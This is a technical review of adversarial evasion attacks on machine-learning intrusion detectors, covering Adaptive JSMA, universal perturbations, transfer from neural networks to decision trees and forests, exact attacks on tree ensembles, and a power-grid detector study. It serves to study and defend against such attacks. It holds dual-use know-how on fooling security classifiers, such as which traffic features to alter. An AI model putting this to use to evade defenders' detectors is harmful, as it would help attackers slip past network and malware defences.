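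The journal version also gives success rates by attack type of 100% for denial of service, 99% for probing, 100% for R2L and 3.99% for U2R. The last figure is almost certainly a misprint for 99%. The preprint lists the classes by number, as "1:100%, 2:99%, 3.99%, 4:100%". A full stop seems to have replaced the colon after the 3, and the journal version then printed 3.99% as a success rate. That rate is also implausible because a rate that rounds to 3.99% requires at least 276 attacked records, and the NSL-KDD test set has only about 200 U2R records.

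The journal version does not state the step size θ or the feature budget. A valid change to a one-hot column always has size 1, but a numerical column could have moved by a tenth of its range or by all of it. The results therefore show how few columns the attack has to change, but not how far it has to move them.

### One set of changes for every record

In nearly every record, the attack set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised the number of operations on access-control files. Records with these values are overwhelmingly benign in the training data, so the network had learned to associate them with harmless traffic.

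Sheatsley and colleagues used this pattern to build universal perturbations, which are fixed sets of changes that work on many different records. Their method, Histogram Sketch Generation, has four steps:

1. Run Adaptive JSMA on half of the test records.
2. Count how often it raised or lowered each column, including the changes it made to satisfy the rules.
3. Take the n most frequent changes, which together form a "sketch".
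4. Apply the sketch to the other half of the test records.

After building the sketch, the attacker can reuse it on new records without computing any derivatives. The table compares it with Adaptive JSMA when each attack targets the network it was built on. The ranges cover the five networks for each dataset:

| Dataset | Columns | Adaptive JSMA success | Changes in the sketch | Sketch success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
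| NSL-KDD | 123 | 99–100% | 6 | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 196 | 100% | 9 | 88–100% |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 99–100% | 41 | 24–42% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 2,700 | 94–99% | 104 | 27–44% |

The sketches worked far better on network records than on images, even though each sketch covers roughly the same share of the features. On NSL-KDD, three changes were sometimes enough to mislead the classifier on more than 80% of the test records. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the skewed features. A single value in a network record can be strong evidence for a class, whereas a pixel means little without its neighbours. The sketches also fooled other models more often than the Adaptive JSMA examples did.

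The paper states that the sketches obey the protocol rules, but a fixed set of changes cannot guarantee this, because switching IRC on does not switch off the service a record already had. The attacker would have to apply the rules again to each record, which could bring the total number of changes above n.

A defender can build the same histogram to find the changes a detector is most sensitive to and watch for them. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by choosing less influential features, but would probably need to change more of them.

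### How many features the attacker controls

So far the attack could choose from all the columns that the rules permit. A real attacker controls only some of them, and a limit on which features the attacker controls is different from a limit on how many the attack changes. An attacker who controls 12 features may need to change only three, but those three must be among the 12.

To test this limit, Sheatsley and colleagues trained a new network on the full NSL-KDD training set. For each attack type, they selected the 100 correctly classified records in which the network was most confident. The network had classified only 17 R2L records correctly, so the total was 317. They then blocked random sets of the 41 original features and ran Adaptive JSMA with the rest. Blocking a categorical feature blocked all of its one-hot columns.

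They tried sets of blocked features of every size from 1 to 41, with at most 1,500 different sets per size. This gives 55,723 sets, and 55,723 × 317 = 17,664,191, the number of adversarial examples they report. That number must count attempts rather than successes, because it includes the case where all 41 features are blocked and the attack can do nothing.

The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 features. With five, it was slightly below 50%. Only 23% of random sets of five contain at least one of the two features that the attack favoured earlier, the service and the access-file count, so those two don't explain this result. The network must have had many other weaknesses. The test was also harder for the attacker because it used confidently classified records, which should be the most difficult to change.

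Sheatsley and colleagues infer that stricter limits on the attacker would make little difference, but their experiment doesn't establish this because attackers don't control a random selection of features. Someone launching a denial-of-service attack decides what to send and when, but not how the victim replies. The average success rate of just under 50% could also combine some sets of five features that nearly always work with others that never do, so a defender needs the result for the particular features an attacker can control.

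Sheatsley and colleagues also meant the random sets to address the objection that changing the wrong features would stop the attack from working. They argue that even if some features must stay fixed, the attacker probably has enough others to work with. This is plausible, but a randomly blocked set may not include the features a given attack depends on.

### Whether protocol rules protect a detector

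The claim that rules add no robustness is based mainly on comparing network records, which have rules, with images, which do not. The attack succeeded about equally often on both. But the two experiments also differ in dataset size, number of classes and type of neural network, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules. A better test would attack the same neural network with and without the rules.

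Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) came closer to such a test in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* and reached the opposite conclusion. They reduced NSL-KDD to 11 features, which lowered their models' accuracy from 77% to 70%, and learned a much fuller set of rules. Their method starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes any that a record in the data violates, which left 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD.

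Unlike the earlier rules, these can link any features to one another. One of them requires the number of bytes sent to be zero if the other side refused the connection. The rules in Adaptive JSMA permit both refused connections and byte counts for TCP, so they would allow a refused connection that had sent data.

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues then compared PGD with a new attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection. Like Adaptive JSMA, it uses a saliency map to increase or decrease one feature at a time. After each attack, they used a solver to try to fix any rule violations by altering up to 20% of the features.

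Up to 82% of the PGD examples broke the rules. Repairing them often undid the attack. On a second dataset, of phishing websites, the repairs restored 34% of the model's accuracy. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, which counts any example that the solver could not repair as correctly classified. A real detector would gain this benefit only if it checked the rules and rejected records that broke them.

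After ten iterations, no more than 10% of JSMA's examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% of PGD's, and the solver could repair almost all of the JSMA examples that did. An attack that changes few features has fewer chances to break a rule. This largely reconciles the two papers, since rules can be a serious obstacle to PGD but only a minor one to JSMA.

How strict the rules are probably matters too. In preliminary tests, Sheatsley and colleagues enforced the fuller rules at every step, which sometimes confined the attack to small regions around the original record. Adaptive JSMA also enforces its rules during the search, but they may be too loose to have this effect. Its high success rate shows that simple protocol rules don't protect an undefended network from an attack that changes few columns, though stricter rules might.

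### From altered records to working attacks

Adaptive JSMA changes the record the detector reads, not the packets that produced it. Sheatsley and colleagues say that crafting traffic by hand to match an altered record is intractable. They suggest that attackers could use a traffic generator like the one behind UNSW-NB15, but do not report testing this.

They also did not check whether the altered attacks would still work. NSL-KDD derives from a 1999 dataset, and they point out that modern hardware and software would behave differently even in a similar network. Success is hard to define for some attacks, such as probes, which are useful only if the attacker learns something from them.

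This problem is particularly clear when the protocol changes. Some denial-of-service attacks send badly formed packet fragments, and under the learned rules the count of these fragments can be nonzero for UDP and ICMP but not for TCP. If the saliency map attack switches such a record to TCP, it sets the count to 0. The new record obeys every rule but no longer describes the original denial-of-service attack.

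Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, a review of realistic attacks on intrusion detectors, illustrate the difference with Slowloris, which ties up a web server by keeping many connections open. In their example, the server closes a connection after 30 seconds of silence, and the original attack leaves 20 to 30 seconds between packets. They consider three altered versions, all of which might fool a model:

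| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Can the traffic exist? | Does the attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | Yes | No, the server closes the connection first |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | No | No |

Rules that link features only to the protocol would accept all three, because TCP permits both columns. Catching the second requires knowing the server's settings, and catching the third requires a rule that compares the two gaps.

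Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also change features without protocol checks, but they treat their results as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that someone could send the traffic. The results of Adaptive JSMA should be read similarly, even though that method applies some rules.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, measured how often altered records contradict themselves. The data was a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a newer traffic dataset, with 82 features. Zaro let the attacks change only the 42 that an attacker can influence, such as packet sizes and timing on the attacker's side, and left server responses and TCP flags alone. The audit used eight identities that hold for every unaltered record, for example:

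bytes per second = total bytes ÷ duration

Between 74% and 93% of the altered records broke an identity that involved a changed feature. Zaro then repeated the main attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step, and detection rates changed little. Under an attack that repeatedly queries the detector, with the largest changes allowed, a convolutional network detected 18.7% of attacks without the recalculation and 20.7% with it. For a transformer, another type of neural network, the rates were 66.7% and 65.6%. Inconsistent records can exaggerate an attack's success, but they did not here.

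The same experiment gives some idea of how much a weak detector may have helped Adaptive JSMA. Before the attacks, Zaro's two neural networks detected at least 99.9% of known attack types. They still detected at least 90.9% under the smaller changes, which at most roughly doubled a typical feature. However, these attacks could change all 42 features, each by a limited amount, whereas Adaptive JSMA changes a few features by an unstated amount. The difference between the two studies' results could come from the detectors, the attacks or the data.

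Even a consistent record may lose its effect when it is converted into traffic. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises the conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for realistic attacks: the attacker must be able to make the change, the attack must keep working, the result must look plausible, and the change must survive the defender's preprocessing. On the last condition, *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that changes to the timing between packets became less effective after the researchers saved the traffic as packet files and extracted the features again.

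Building the traffic packet by packet avoids part of the problem. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains an attack that chooses each packet's header length, payload length, flags and delay. The connection's features then follow from its packets, so the average packet length cannot contradict the total. Training also rewards the attack for preserving its purpose, defined by requirements such as a high sending rate for a flood or a low one for Slowloris.

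You et al. report an average evasion rate of 92.78% on three traffic datasets. Their attacker does not know the detector's features or weights but can submit traffic and see the response. High evasion rates therefore seem possible without records that could not occur in real traffic, at least where attackers can test their traffic against the detector in advance.

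## Transfer from neural networks to decision trees and forests

Adaptive JSMA fooled the neural networks it attacked almost every time, but decision trees misclassified only a minority of the same altered records. JSMA can attack a tree only through a surrogate network, and whether an altered record also fools the tree depends largely on where the tree's thresholds lie.

### Why an example may not transfer

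Take a tree that tests only an applicant's savings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- below 0.45: refuse
- from 0.45 to 0.8: approve
- above 0.8: refuse

The last rule looks odd, but a tree can learn it if the few applicants with very high savings in the training data happened to default. Suppose the applicant has savings of 0.3, and the surrogate network approves the loan once savings exceed 0.38. JSMA raises savings once, by θ:

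| θ | Savings after the change | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | Approve | Refuse |

The attack fools the network at θ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the white-box success rate does not show that these step sizes affect the tree differently. With θ = 0.1, savings stay below the tree's first split, so the tree's output does not change. With θ = 0.3, savings land between the two splits and both models approve. With θ = 0.6, savings pass the second split and the tree refuses again.

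A random forest has many thresholds for the same column, which makes its response more gradual. Suppose four trees approve once savings pass 0.35, 0.42, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, and a fifth refuses regardless of savings. At 0.40 only one tree approves. The forest approves once savings pass 0.5, when three of the five trees do. An example that barely crosses the network's decision boundary may therefore change the predictions of a few trees without changing the forest's.

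Kantchelian and colleagues note that software for building trees generally puts the threshold for a 0/1 column, such as a one-hot column, at 0.5. Raising a one-hot column from 0 to 0.4 therefore changes a neural network's scores but not the tree's output. Raising it to 0.6 has the same effect on the tree as raising it to 1.

The tree may also use different columns from the network. If no path through a tree has more than five tests, its prediction for any one row depends on at most five of the 123 columns in NSL-KDD. If the attack changes four columns that the tree doesn't test for that row, the row reaches the same leaf, however large the changes are.

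Finally, JSMA stops as soon as the surrogate outputs the target class, so its examples lie just past the surrogate's boundary. In the savings example, an attack with θ = 0.1 stops at 0.40. One more step would take savings to 0.50, where the tree also outputs the target class. But extra steps don't always help. After six steps in total, savings would be at 0.90, where the tree predicts refusal.

### An early result on handwritten digits

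In their 2016 study of transfer, Papernot and colleagues found that decision trees were the easiest models to fool. They trained five kinds of model on the MNIST digits:

- a neural network
- logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability
- a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples
- a decision tree
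- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training examples

They then crafted examples on each model and tested them on the others. The tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on which model they came from, including 87.42% of those crafted on logistic regression. The neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. Even a vote of all five models misclassified up to 44.14%.

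Sheatsley and colleagues cite this study as evidence of how JSMA examples transfer, but it used other attacks. It used FGSM, with a limit of 0.25, for the neural network and logistic regression. Unlike JSMA, which changes only a few pixels, FGSM changes every pixel, so it is likely to cross some of the tree's thresholds whichever pixels the tree tests.

The 2016 study also counted any wrong digit as a success, whereas JSMA aims for one particular class. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a large study of image classifiers found that untargeted examples transfer easily but targeted ones rarely keep their target label. This distinction matters for both network datasets because they have more than two classes.

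Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Logistic regression models misclassified over 94% of the adversarial examples made for each other and neural networks at least 49%, while decision trees were more resistant. The researchers suggest this is because trees are not differentiable.

The size of the changes may be just as important. The attack on trees moves an input into a nearby leaf with a different label. It changed the digits by an average of only 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on the other models. A change that only just reaches a new leaf in one tree can easily fail to cross the thresholds in another.

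### Adaptive JSMA against trees

Sheatsley and colleagues tested transfer with five surrogate networks for each dataset. They used both Adaptive JSMA, which picks changes for each record, and universal perturbations, which apply the same changes to every record. The table below shows the mean transfer rate over the five surrogates, with the range in brackets:

| Model tested | NSL-KDD, Adaptive JSMA | NSL-KDD, universal (6 columns) | UNSW-NB15, Adaptive JSMA | UNSW-NB15, universal (9 columns) |
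|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other neural networks | 68% (51–93%) | 100% | 79% (50–97%) | 96% (77–100%) |
| Logistic regression | 36% (24–49%) | 81% (65–98%) | 65% (53–72%) | 86% (73–99%) |
| Support vector machine | 43% (34–55%) | 86% (82–93%) | 67% (48–81%) | 99% (96–100%) |
| Decision tree | 33% (25–41%) | 27% (16–50%) | 17% (8–29%) | 23% (13–29%) |
| Nearest neighbours | 25% (17–44%) | 38% (19–59%) | 38% (25–53%) | 42% (30–62%) |

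With Adaptive JSMA on NSL-KDD, the tree was hardly more resistant than logistic regression, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was more resistant than either. The tree was much more resistant on UNSW-NB15, where its rate was about a quarter of those for logistic regression and the support vector machine. It also stood out for its resistance to the universal perturbations on both datasets.

Sheatsley and colleagues think Adaptive JSMA transfers poorly because it stops as soon as it fools the surrogate. They expect further changes to raise the transfer rate. The universal perturbations partly test this idea, because they make all six or nine changes even if fewer would be enough.

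Their explanation fits the logistic regression results well, as the transfer rate on NSL-KDD more than doubled. Logistic regression adds up the effects of all the columns, so every change in the right direction brings the record closer to the target class. The tree's transfer rate on NSL-KDD fell for four of the five surrogates and rose from 27% to 50% for the other. On UNSW-NB15, it rose for four and stayed the same for one. Stopping early can therefore explain only part of the tree's resistance.

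The choice of columns may explain more. Tree-building algorithms favour splits that separate many training records at once, so a value that is strong evidence but uncommon may never become a split. The IRC service, which Adaptive JSMA usually switched on, could be such a value. If a tree doesn't test for IRC, switching it on won't change the tree's prediction. However, the universal perturbations also differ from Adaptive JSMA in using the same columns for every record, so the comparison can't separate the effect of making more changes from the effect of choosing different columns.

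For one of the NSL-KDD surrogates, Sheatsley and colleagues also varied the number of columns changed by the universal perturbation from 1 to 11. With six to nine columns, more than 70% of the examples fooled most kinds of model. They single out this range although they tested up to 11 columns, which suggests that changing more columns does not always improve transfer. The decision tree was an exception to the high success rates. This surrogate's six-column perturbation fooled it in only 20% of cases, compared with 79% for logistic regression, 82% for the support vector machine and 59% for nearest neighbours.

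The same study includes MNIST, so its results can be roughly compared with those from 2016. Adaptive JSMA examples fooled a tree 14% to 19% of the time, compared with 47% to 89% in 2016. The later attack changed fewer pixels and had to cause misclassification as a particular digit, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a tree's vulnerability to transfer depends heavily on the attack.

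On MNIST, the transfer rate to the decision tree appears to be higher for universal perturbations, with a mean of 23% compared with 17% for Adaptive JSMA. But the universal perturbations fooled their own surrogates much less often, so they fooled both models in only about 8% of all attempts, compared with 17% for Adaptive JSMA.

On the traffic signs, which have 2,700 features, only 1% to 3% of Adaptive JSMA examples transferred to the tree, and no more than 3% transferred to other neural networks. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that models have more ways to separate the classes when there are more features, so their boundaries are less alike. A low rate for a tree is therefore little evidence about trees in particular, unless the same examples fool other models much more often.

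### Errors that the attack did not cause

The table of transfer rates does not show how the trees classified the records before the attack. Sheatsley and colleagues attacked only records that the surrogate had not already labelled benign, but the tree may already have labelled some of them benign. If it had done so for 20%, a transfer rate of 33% would mean that the attack added only about 13 percentage points. The true share could be higher or lower, but a model with a test accuracy near 77%, like the networks in this study, makes enough errors to affect how the transfer rate should be interpreted.

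Random changes can also fool a model, so a useful test needs two controls, the error rate on unaltered rows and the error rate after random changes of the same size. For JSMA, the random changes would alter the same number of columns by the same amounts, but the columns would be chosen at random. If JSMA doesn't raise the error rate more than these random changes do, its saliency map isn't helping against the tree.

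A malware test in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) shows why these controls matter. The target was a random forest of 200 trees that classified Windows programs using 30 features from the EMBER2018 dataset. The surrogate was a small neural network trained on the forest's outputs. The forest classified 88.20% of the test programs correctly, and the surrogate 73.97%.

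The attacks were FGSM and PGD, not JSMA, so they could change all 30 features at once. The limit ε is in standard deviations of each feature:

| ε | Forest's error rate after FGSM | Forest's error rate after PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% |

What Alevcan and colleagues call attack success rates include the 11.8% of programs that the forest misclassifies without any attack. At ε = 0.01, FGSM therefore added only about 7 of the 19 percentage points. The rates also include harmless programs that the forest labels as malware after the attack, which doesn't help an attacker evade detection. The share of malware that the forest caught is a better measure of evasion. At ε = 0.15, it fell from 89.3% to 47.5% under FGSM and to 56.4% under PGD. These are large drops, but without a random-noise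 control, it isn't clear how much they depend on the direction of the changes.

Alevcan and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that PGD transfers less well because its repeated steps fit the surrogate too closely. Their transferability score is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the surrogate. Working backwards from the published scores gives a success rate of about 66% on the surrogate for both attacks at every ε. If PGD had overfitted the surrogate, it should have fooled the surrogate more often than FGSM did. A surrogate success rate that stays the same as ε rises from 0.01 to 0.20 is also implausible, and it contradicts their statement that the rate rises with ε.

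The size of the changes is a simpler explanation, but only a partial one. At the same ε, PGD moved the programs 16% to 23% less than FGSM in Euclidean distance, so it probably crossed fewer thresholds. PGD's changes at ε = 0.10 were about as large as FGSM's at ε = 0.078. The error rate was 36.2% for PGD at ε = 0.10 and 38.9% for FGSM at ε = 0.075, so matching the sizes reduces the difference from 9 points to about 3. At PGD's largest setting, however, matching the sizes still leaves a difference of almost 8 points.

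Some of the 30 features are yes/no flags, such as whether the program has a digital signature. The standard deviation of a 0/1 column is at most 0.5, so even at ε = 0.20 the attack moves a flag by no more than 0.1. If the forest splits flags at 0.5, these changes can't affect it, and the drop in detection must come from features such as file size and byte statistics.

Nassiri et al. included a random-noise control when they transferred a version of PGD to XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree model. They trained a surrogate network to imitate XGBoost's probabilities, and it agreed with XGBoost's predictions on about 98% to 99% of unaltered rows. They attacked only rows that XGBoost had classified correctly, so existing errors could not count as successful attacks. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from smart devices, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's predictions at ε = 0.50, while random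 noise with the same limit changed 26.1%. The largest difference between the attack and the noise was 52 percentage points on N-BaIoT, at ε = 0.10, and 38.5 points on CIC-IDS2017.

Transfer from a neural network to a tree ensemble can therefore work much better than random noise. However, the noise was a weak control because it was drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each feature. The average size of its changes was ε/2, while PGD can move every feature by the full ε. Some of the difference may come from larger changes crossing more of the trees' thresholds. Zaro used a stricter control, which moves each feature by the full ε and randomises only the direction.

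In Zaro's tests, neither transferred adversarial examples nor random changes had much effect on tree ensembles. With the largest changes, a random forest still detected 100.0% of attacks and XGBoost 99.9%, whether the changes came from FGSM, PGD or the random control. The same transferred PGD examples lowered a convolutional network's detection rate to 75.8%, while random changes lowered it only to 96.7%.

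Nassiri et al. and Zaro got opposite results for XGBoost on the same dataset, CIC-IDS2017. One possible reason is that Nassiri et al. let the attack change every column, while Zaro blocked columns outside the attacker's control, such as those describing the server's replies. Zaro suggests that the trees may rely on the blocked columns but did not check this.

The data preparation in Nassiri et al. lends some support to that idea. They removed seven columns that could each separate attacks from benign traffic with over 97% accuracy, four of which describe the sizes of the server's replies. Zaro's trees could use such columns, which the attacker couldn't change, but the XGBoost model of Nassiri et al. could not use them. This remains a hypothesis because the two studies also differ in training size, in how they scale ε and in the threshold for raising an alarm.

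### Attacking the trees directly

An attacker who knows the tree does not need a surrogate. The notebook *ART decision tree classifier attack* demonstrates the method from the 2016 transfer study. The method starts at the leaf the row reaches, moves up one level and searches the neighbouring branch for a leaf with a different label. It then changes only the features tested on the way to that leaf, two in the notebook's small example.

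Finding a change that evades the classifier is harder for a forest than for a single tree, because a change that moves the row to a better leaf in one tree may move it to a worse leaf in another. Kantchelian and colleagues solve the problem exactly by turning it into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. An ensemble's output depends only on which side of each threshold a row falls, so the solver can search over the outcomes of these tests instead of every possible value of each feature.

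A small invented ensemble shows how this works. It has two trees and approves an applicant if their values add up to more than 0:

Tree 1: −1 if savings are below 0.45, otherwise +2
Tree 2: +1 if duration is below 0.4; otherwise −2 if savings are below 0.6, and +0.5 if not

An applicant with savings of 0.3 and a duration of 0.6 gets −1 − 2 = −3, so the ensemble refuses the loan. The program has one variable for each test, equal to 1 if the answer is yes:

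p₁: savings are below 0.45
p₂: savings are below 0.6
q: duration is below 0.4

It also has a variable for every leaf, equal to 1 if the row reaches that leaf. The solver must then satisfy three sets of conditions:

1. The tests must be consistent. Savings below 0.45 are also below 0.6, so p₁ ≤ p₂.
2. Each tree must have exactly one active leaf, and that leaf must match the answers to the tests above it.
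3. The values of the active leaves must add up to more than 0.

Among all the solutions, the solver looks for the one with the lowest cost. To minimise the number of changed features, the cost is (1 − p₁) + q. The first term is 1 if savings have to leave their original range, and the second is 1 if duration does. This example has only six possible combinations:

| Savings | Duration | Total | Result | Features changed | Largest change |
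|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | 0.4 or more | −3 | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.4 or more | 0 | Refuse | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 or more | 0.4 or more | 2.5 | **Approve** | 1 | 0.3 |
| Below 0.45 | Below 0.4 | 0 | Refuse | 1 | Just over 0.2 |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | Below 0.4 | 3 | **Approve** | 2 | Just over 0.2 |
| 0.6 or more | Below 0.4 | 3 | **Approve** | 2 | 0.3 |

An attacker who wants to change as few features as possible does best by raising savings to 0.6. One who wants to keep the largest change small does better by raising savings to 0.45 and cutting the duration to just below 0.4. The trade-off between the size and the number of changes therefore exists for trees too, but it depends on thresholds instead of derivatives.

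With hundreds of trees, the number of possible combinations of leaves is enormous. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding any row with the desired output is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. The proof converts a standard logic problem into an ensemble with one tree per clause. Each tree adds 1 if its clause is true and subtracts the total number of clauses if it is false, so the sum is positive only if every clause is true. Ordinary ensembles are usually much easier than this worst case, and the solver ran in acceptable time on the models they tested.

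In one study's tests on digits, tree ensembles could be evaded with smaller changes than logistic regression, a support vector machine or a three-layer neural network, although their accuracy was competitive. Transfer tests can't show how small a change is enough to evade a model, because a transfer may fail just because the surrogate pointed to the wrong columns or the attack stopped at the wrong place.

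Kantchelian and colleagues also used their approximate attack as a defence. They generated more than 11 million altered digits and added them to the training data as they built a boosted-tree model. The resulting model was as accurate as the original and harder to fool than any other they tested.

### What a low transfer rate leaves open

A low transfer rate shows only that one surrogate and one attack failed to find many rows that fool the forest, and many such rows may still exist. An attacker might find more of them by using larger steps, continuing to change each row after it fools the surrogate, or training the surrogate on the forest's predictions instead of on separate data. Papernot and colleagues report that surrogates trained this way can match more than 80% of the labels assigned by many kinds of model.

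An attacker who can see the forest's scores does not need a surrogate. Zaro tested SimBA, an attack that moves one feature at a time up or down by ε and keeps each change that lowers the detector's score for "attack". Even at ε = 0.5, which multiplies a typical feature by about five, the random forest detected 99.8% of attacks and XGBoost 99.3%.

However, SimBA can overshoot, as JSMA did in the savings example. If a row evades detection only when a feature lies between two thresholds, a jump of exactly ε may pass over both. Zaro therefore wrote a second attack that reads the thresholds from the trees and tries values just below and above them. On a smaller sample of records, this attack lowered detection only slightly, to 99.3% for the forest and 99.2% for XGBoost.

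That attack still changes one feature at a time, so it could miss changes that work only in combination. To check for these, Zaro ran the exact search of Kantchelian and colleagues with the same limits. At ε = 0.5, the solver proved that at least 98.8% of the attacks could not evade the forest through any allowed change, and at least 99.3% could not evade XGBoost. It found 55 ways to evade detection across all runs and left 49 cases undecided.

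Zaro's forest and the digit ensembles of Kantchelian and colleagues support opposite conclusions about whether trees are robust. Both conclusions rest on direct searches, which are much stronger evidence than a transfer rate. The difference could come from the data or from the columns that Zaro's attacker could not change.

Zaro's proof also applies only to changes within the limit ε, so it doesn't cover JSMA with a large θ, which may move two or three features across their full range. A defender could cover this case by running the exact search for the evasion that changes the fewest features. Kantchelian and colleagues' method also accepts a different weight for each feature, so the defender can give more weight to changes in features that are hard for an attacker to control.

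## A power-grid intrusion detector tested across many settings

A transfer test that uses only one step size (θ) and one feature budget (γ) may miss the combination that would fool a tree-based model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) crafted JSMA examples on a neural network at many combinations of the two, then tested them on a random forest and a decision tree trained to detect attacks on a power grid. Some combinations hid many attacks from both models, while others made the attacks easier to detect than before. A revised journal version with the same title (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports much smaller losses in detection performance, and both versions contain inconsistent figures.

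### The data and the attack

The data comes from a scaled-down power system built by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It has two generators and four relays, each of which controls a circuit breaker. Four measuring units record voltages, currents and frequency against a common clock. Each unit supplies 29 columns, and control-panel, relay and security logs supply another 12, for 128 in total. Of the 78,377 rows, 55,663 are malicious and 22,714 benign. A malicious row might be recorded while an attacker is opening a breaker remotely or faking the readings of a fault.

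Anthi and colleagues trained a random forest and J48, a decision tree from the Weka software package, on about 60% of the rows. In the preprint, the other 40% form a test set of 22,362 malicious and 8,989 benign rows. The journal version keeps the same number of benign test rows but only 3,596 malicious ones, and balances the training set at 13,725 rows per class. (Its text gives the number of malicious test rows as 3,560 and describes them as 40% of the malicious data. The results add up to 3,596, which is 40% of the number of benign rows.)

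The assumed attacker is an insider, such as the chief network engineer, who has the data and knows the features but not the detector's algorithm. The attacker trains a surrogate model, in this case a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network). Anthi and colleagues used the CleverHans library to alter only the malicious rows, then mixed them with the unaltered benign rows. Neither version reports how often the altered rows fooled the surrogate, so readers can't calculate a transfer rate.

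Both versions define θ as the share of features to change and γ as the amount of noise, which is the reverse of what CleverHans does. But Anthi and colleagues use the CleverHans meanings when they discuss their example rows in the journal version, saying that a higher θ changes values more and a higher γ changes more features. The rows themselves don't show which meaning is right, because θ and γ are equal in every one. The CleverHans meanings are the safer reading, since the code determines what the attack did. Under them, θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4 let the attack raise up to 50 of the 128 columns by a fifth of their range. Under the paper's stated definitions, the attack could raise only 24 columns, by two fifths of their range.

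The example rows have a more serious problem. These are three of the columns the preprint lists for one malicious row:

| Setting | Voltage angle, relay 1 | Frequency change, relay 2 | Current, relay 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.764515 | 0.361399 | 0.008482 |
| θ = 0.1, γ = 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.361 | 0.00848 |
| θ = 0.9, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.538 | 0.0086 |

With both settings at 0.1, rounding to three significant digits explains every difference from the original, so the attack doesn't appear to have changed these columns. With both at 0.9, the voltage angle goes to its maximum, as expected. But a step of 0.9 would also have taken the frequency change to 1, not 0.538, and the current to about 0.91. This could be because the researchers rescaled the rows after the attack, which would shift columns that JSMA never selected. The trees might then have responded partly to the rescaling. Processing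 unaltered malicious rows in the same way would show whether the processing alone changes the trees' predictions.

### Some settings made attacks easier to detect

Anthi and colleagues measure performance with a weighted F1 score. They calculate F1 once with malicious rows as the class to find and once with benign rows, then average the two in proportion to the number of rows:

weighted F1 = (malicious rows × malicious F1 + benign rows × benign F1) ÷ all rows

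The number of malicious rows detected is easier to interpret. The table gives both for the preprint, with F1 for the altered rows recalculated from the published counts:

| Model | Setting | Malicious rows detected, of 22,362 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Unaltered rows | About 84% | 0.67 |
| Random forest | θ = 0.2, γ = 0.4 | 12,630 (56%) | 0.51 |
| Random forest | θ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 | 21,338 (95%) | 0.74 |
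| J48 | Unaltered rows | About 76% | 0.66 |
| J48 | θ = 0.1, γ = 0.3 | 10,037 (45%) | 0.46 |
| J48 | θ = 0.3, γ = 0.2 | 18,259 (82%) | 0.69 |

(The two detection rates for unaltered rows are estimates, worked out from the reported F1 scores and the benign results.)

The forest missed 9,732 malicious rows at one setting and 1,024 at the other. At most settings its F1 was higher than on unaltered rows, while J48's was usually lower. A higher F1 is bad for the attacker in this experiment, because the benign rows never change, so F1 can rise only if the model detects more malicious rows. Anthi and colleagues, however, suggest that a higher F1 isn't necessarily bad for the attacker.

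The paper calls θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4 the optimal choice for an attacker, but that choice came from testing every combination on the forest itself, which the paper's attacker can't do. A combination chosen at random would more often have made the attacks easier for the forest to detect.

A larger step can take a value past the range that a tree classifies as benign, so detection need not fall steadily as θ rises. More surprisingly, changing γ alone can reverse the result. In the journal version, J48's F1 at θ = 0.1 was 3 points above its score on unaltered rows when γ was 0.2, but fell to its lowest level when γ was 0.5. If the attack worked as CleverHans is written, any row that the surrogate misclassified within the smaller budget is identical in both tests, so the whole difference must come from rows for which 24 changed columns were not enough. J48 detected roughly 1,400 fewer rows at γ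 = 0.5, so at γ = 0.2 the attack must have failed against its own surrogate on at least 39% of the malicious rows.

### Errors in the published results

The preprint reports that F1 fell by 16 percentage points for the random forest and 20 for J48. However, its text gives the forest's lowest F1 as 0.57, only 10 points below its original 0.67. The published counts give 0.51, so the 16-point loss is probably right and 0.57 a mistake. The counts also confirm that J48's F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.46.

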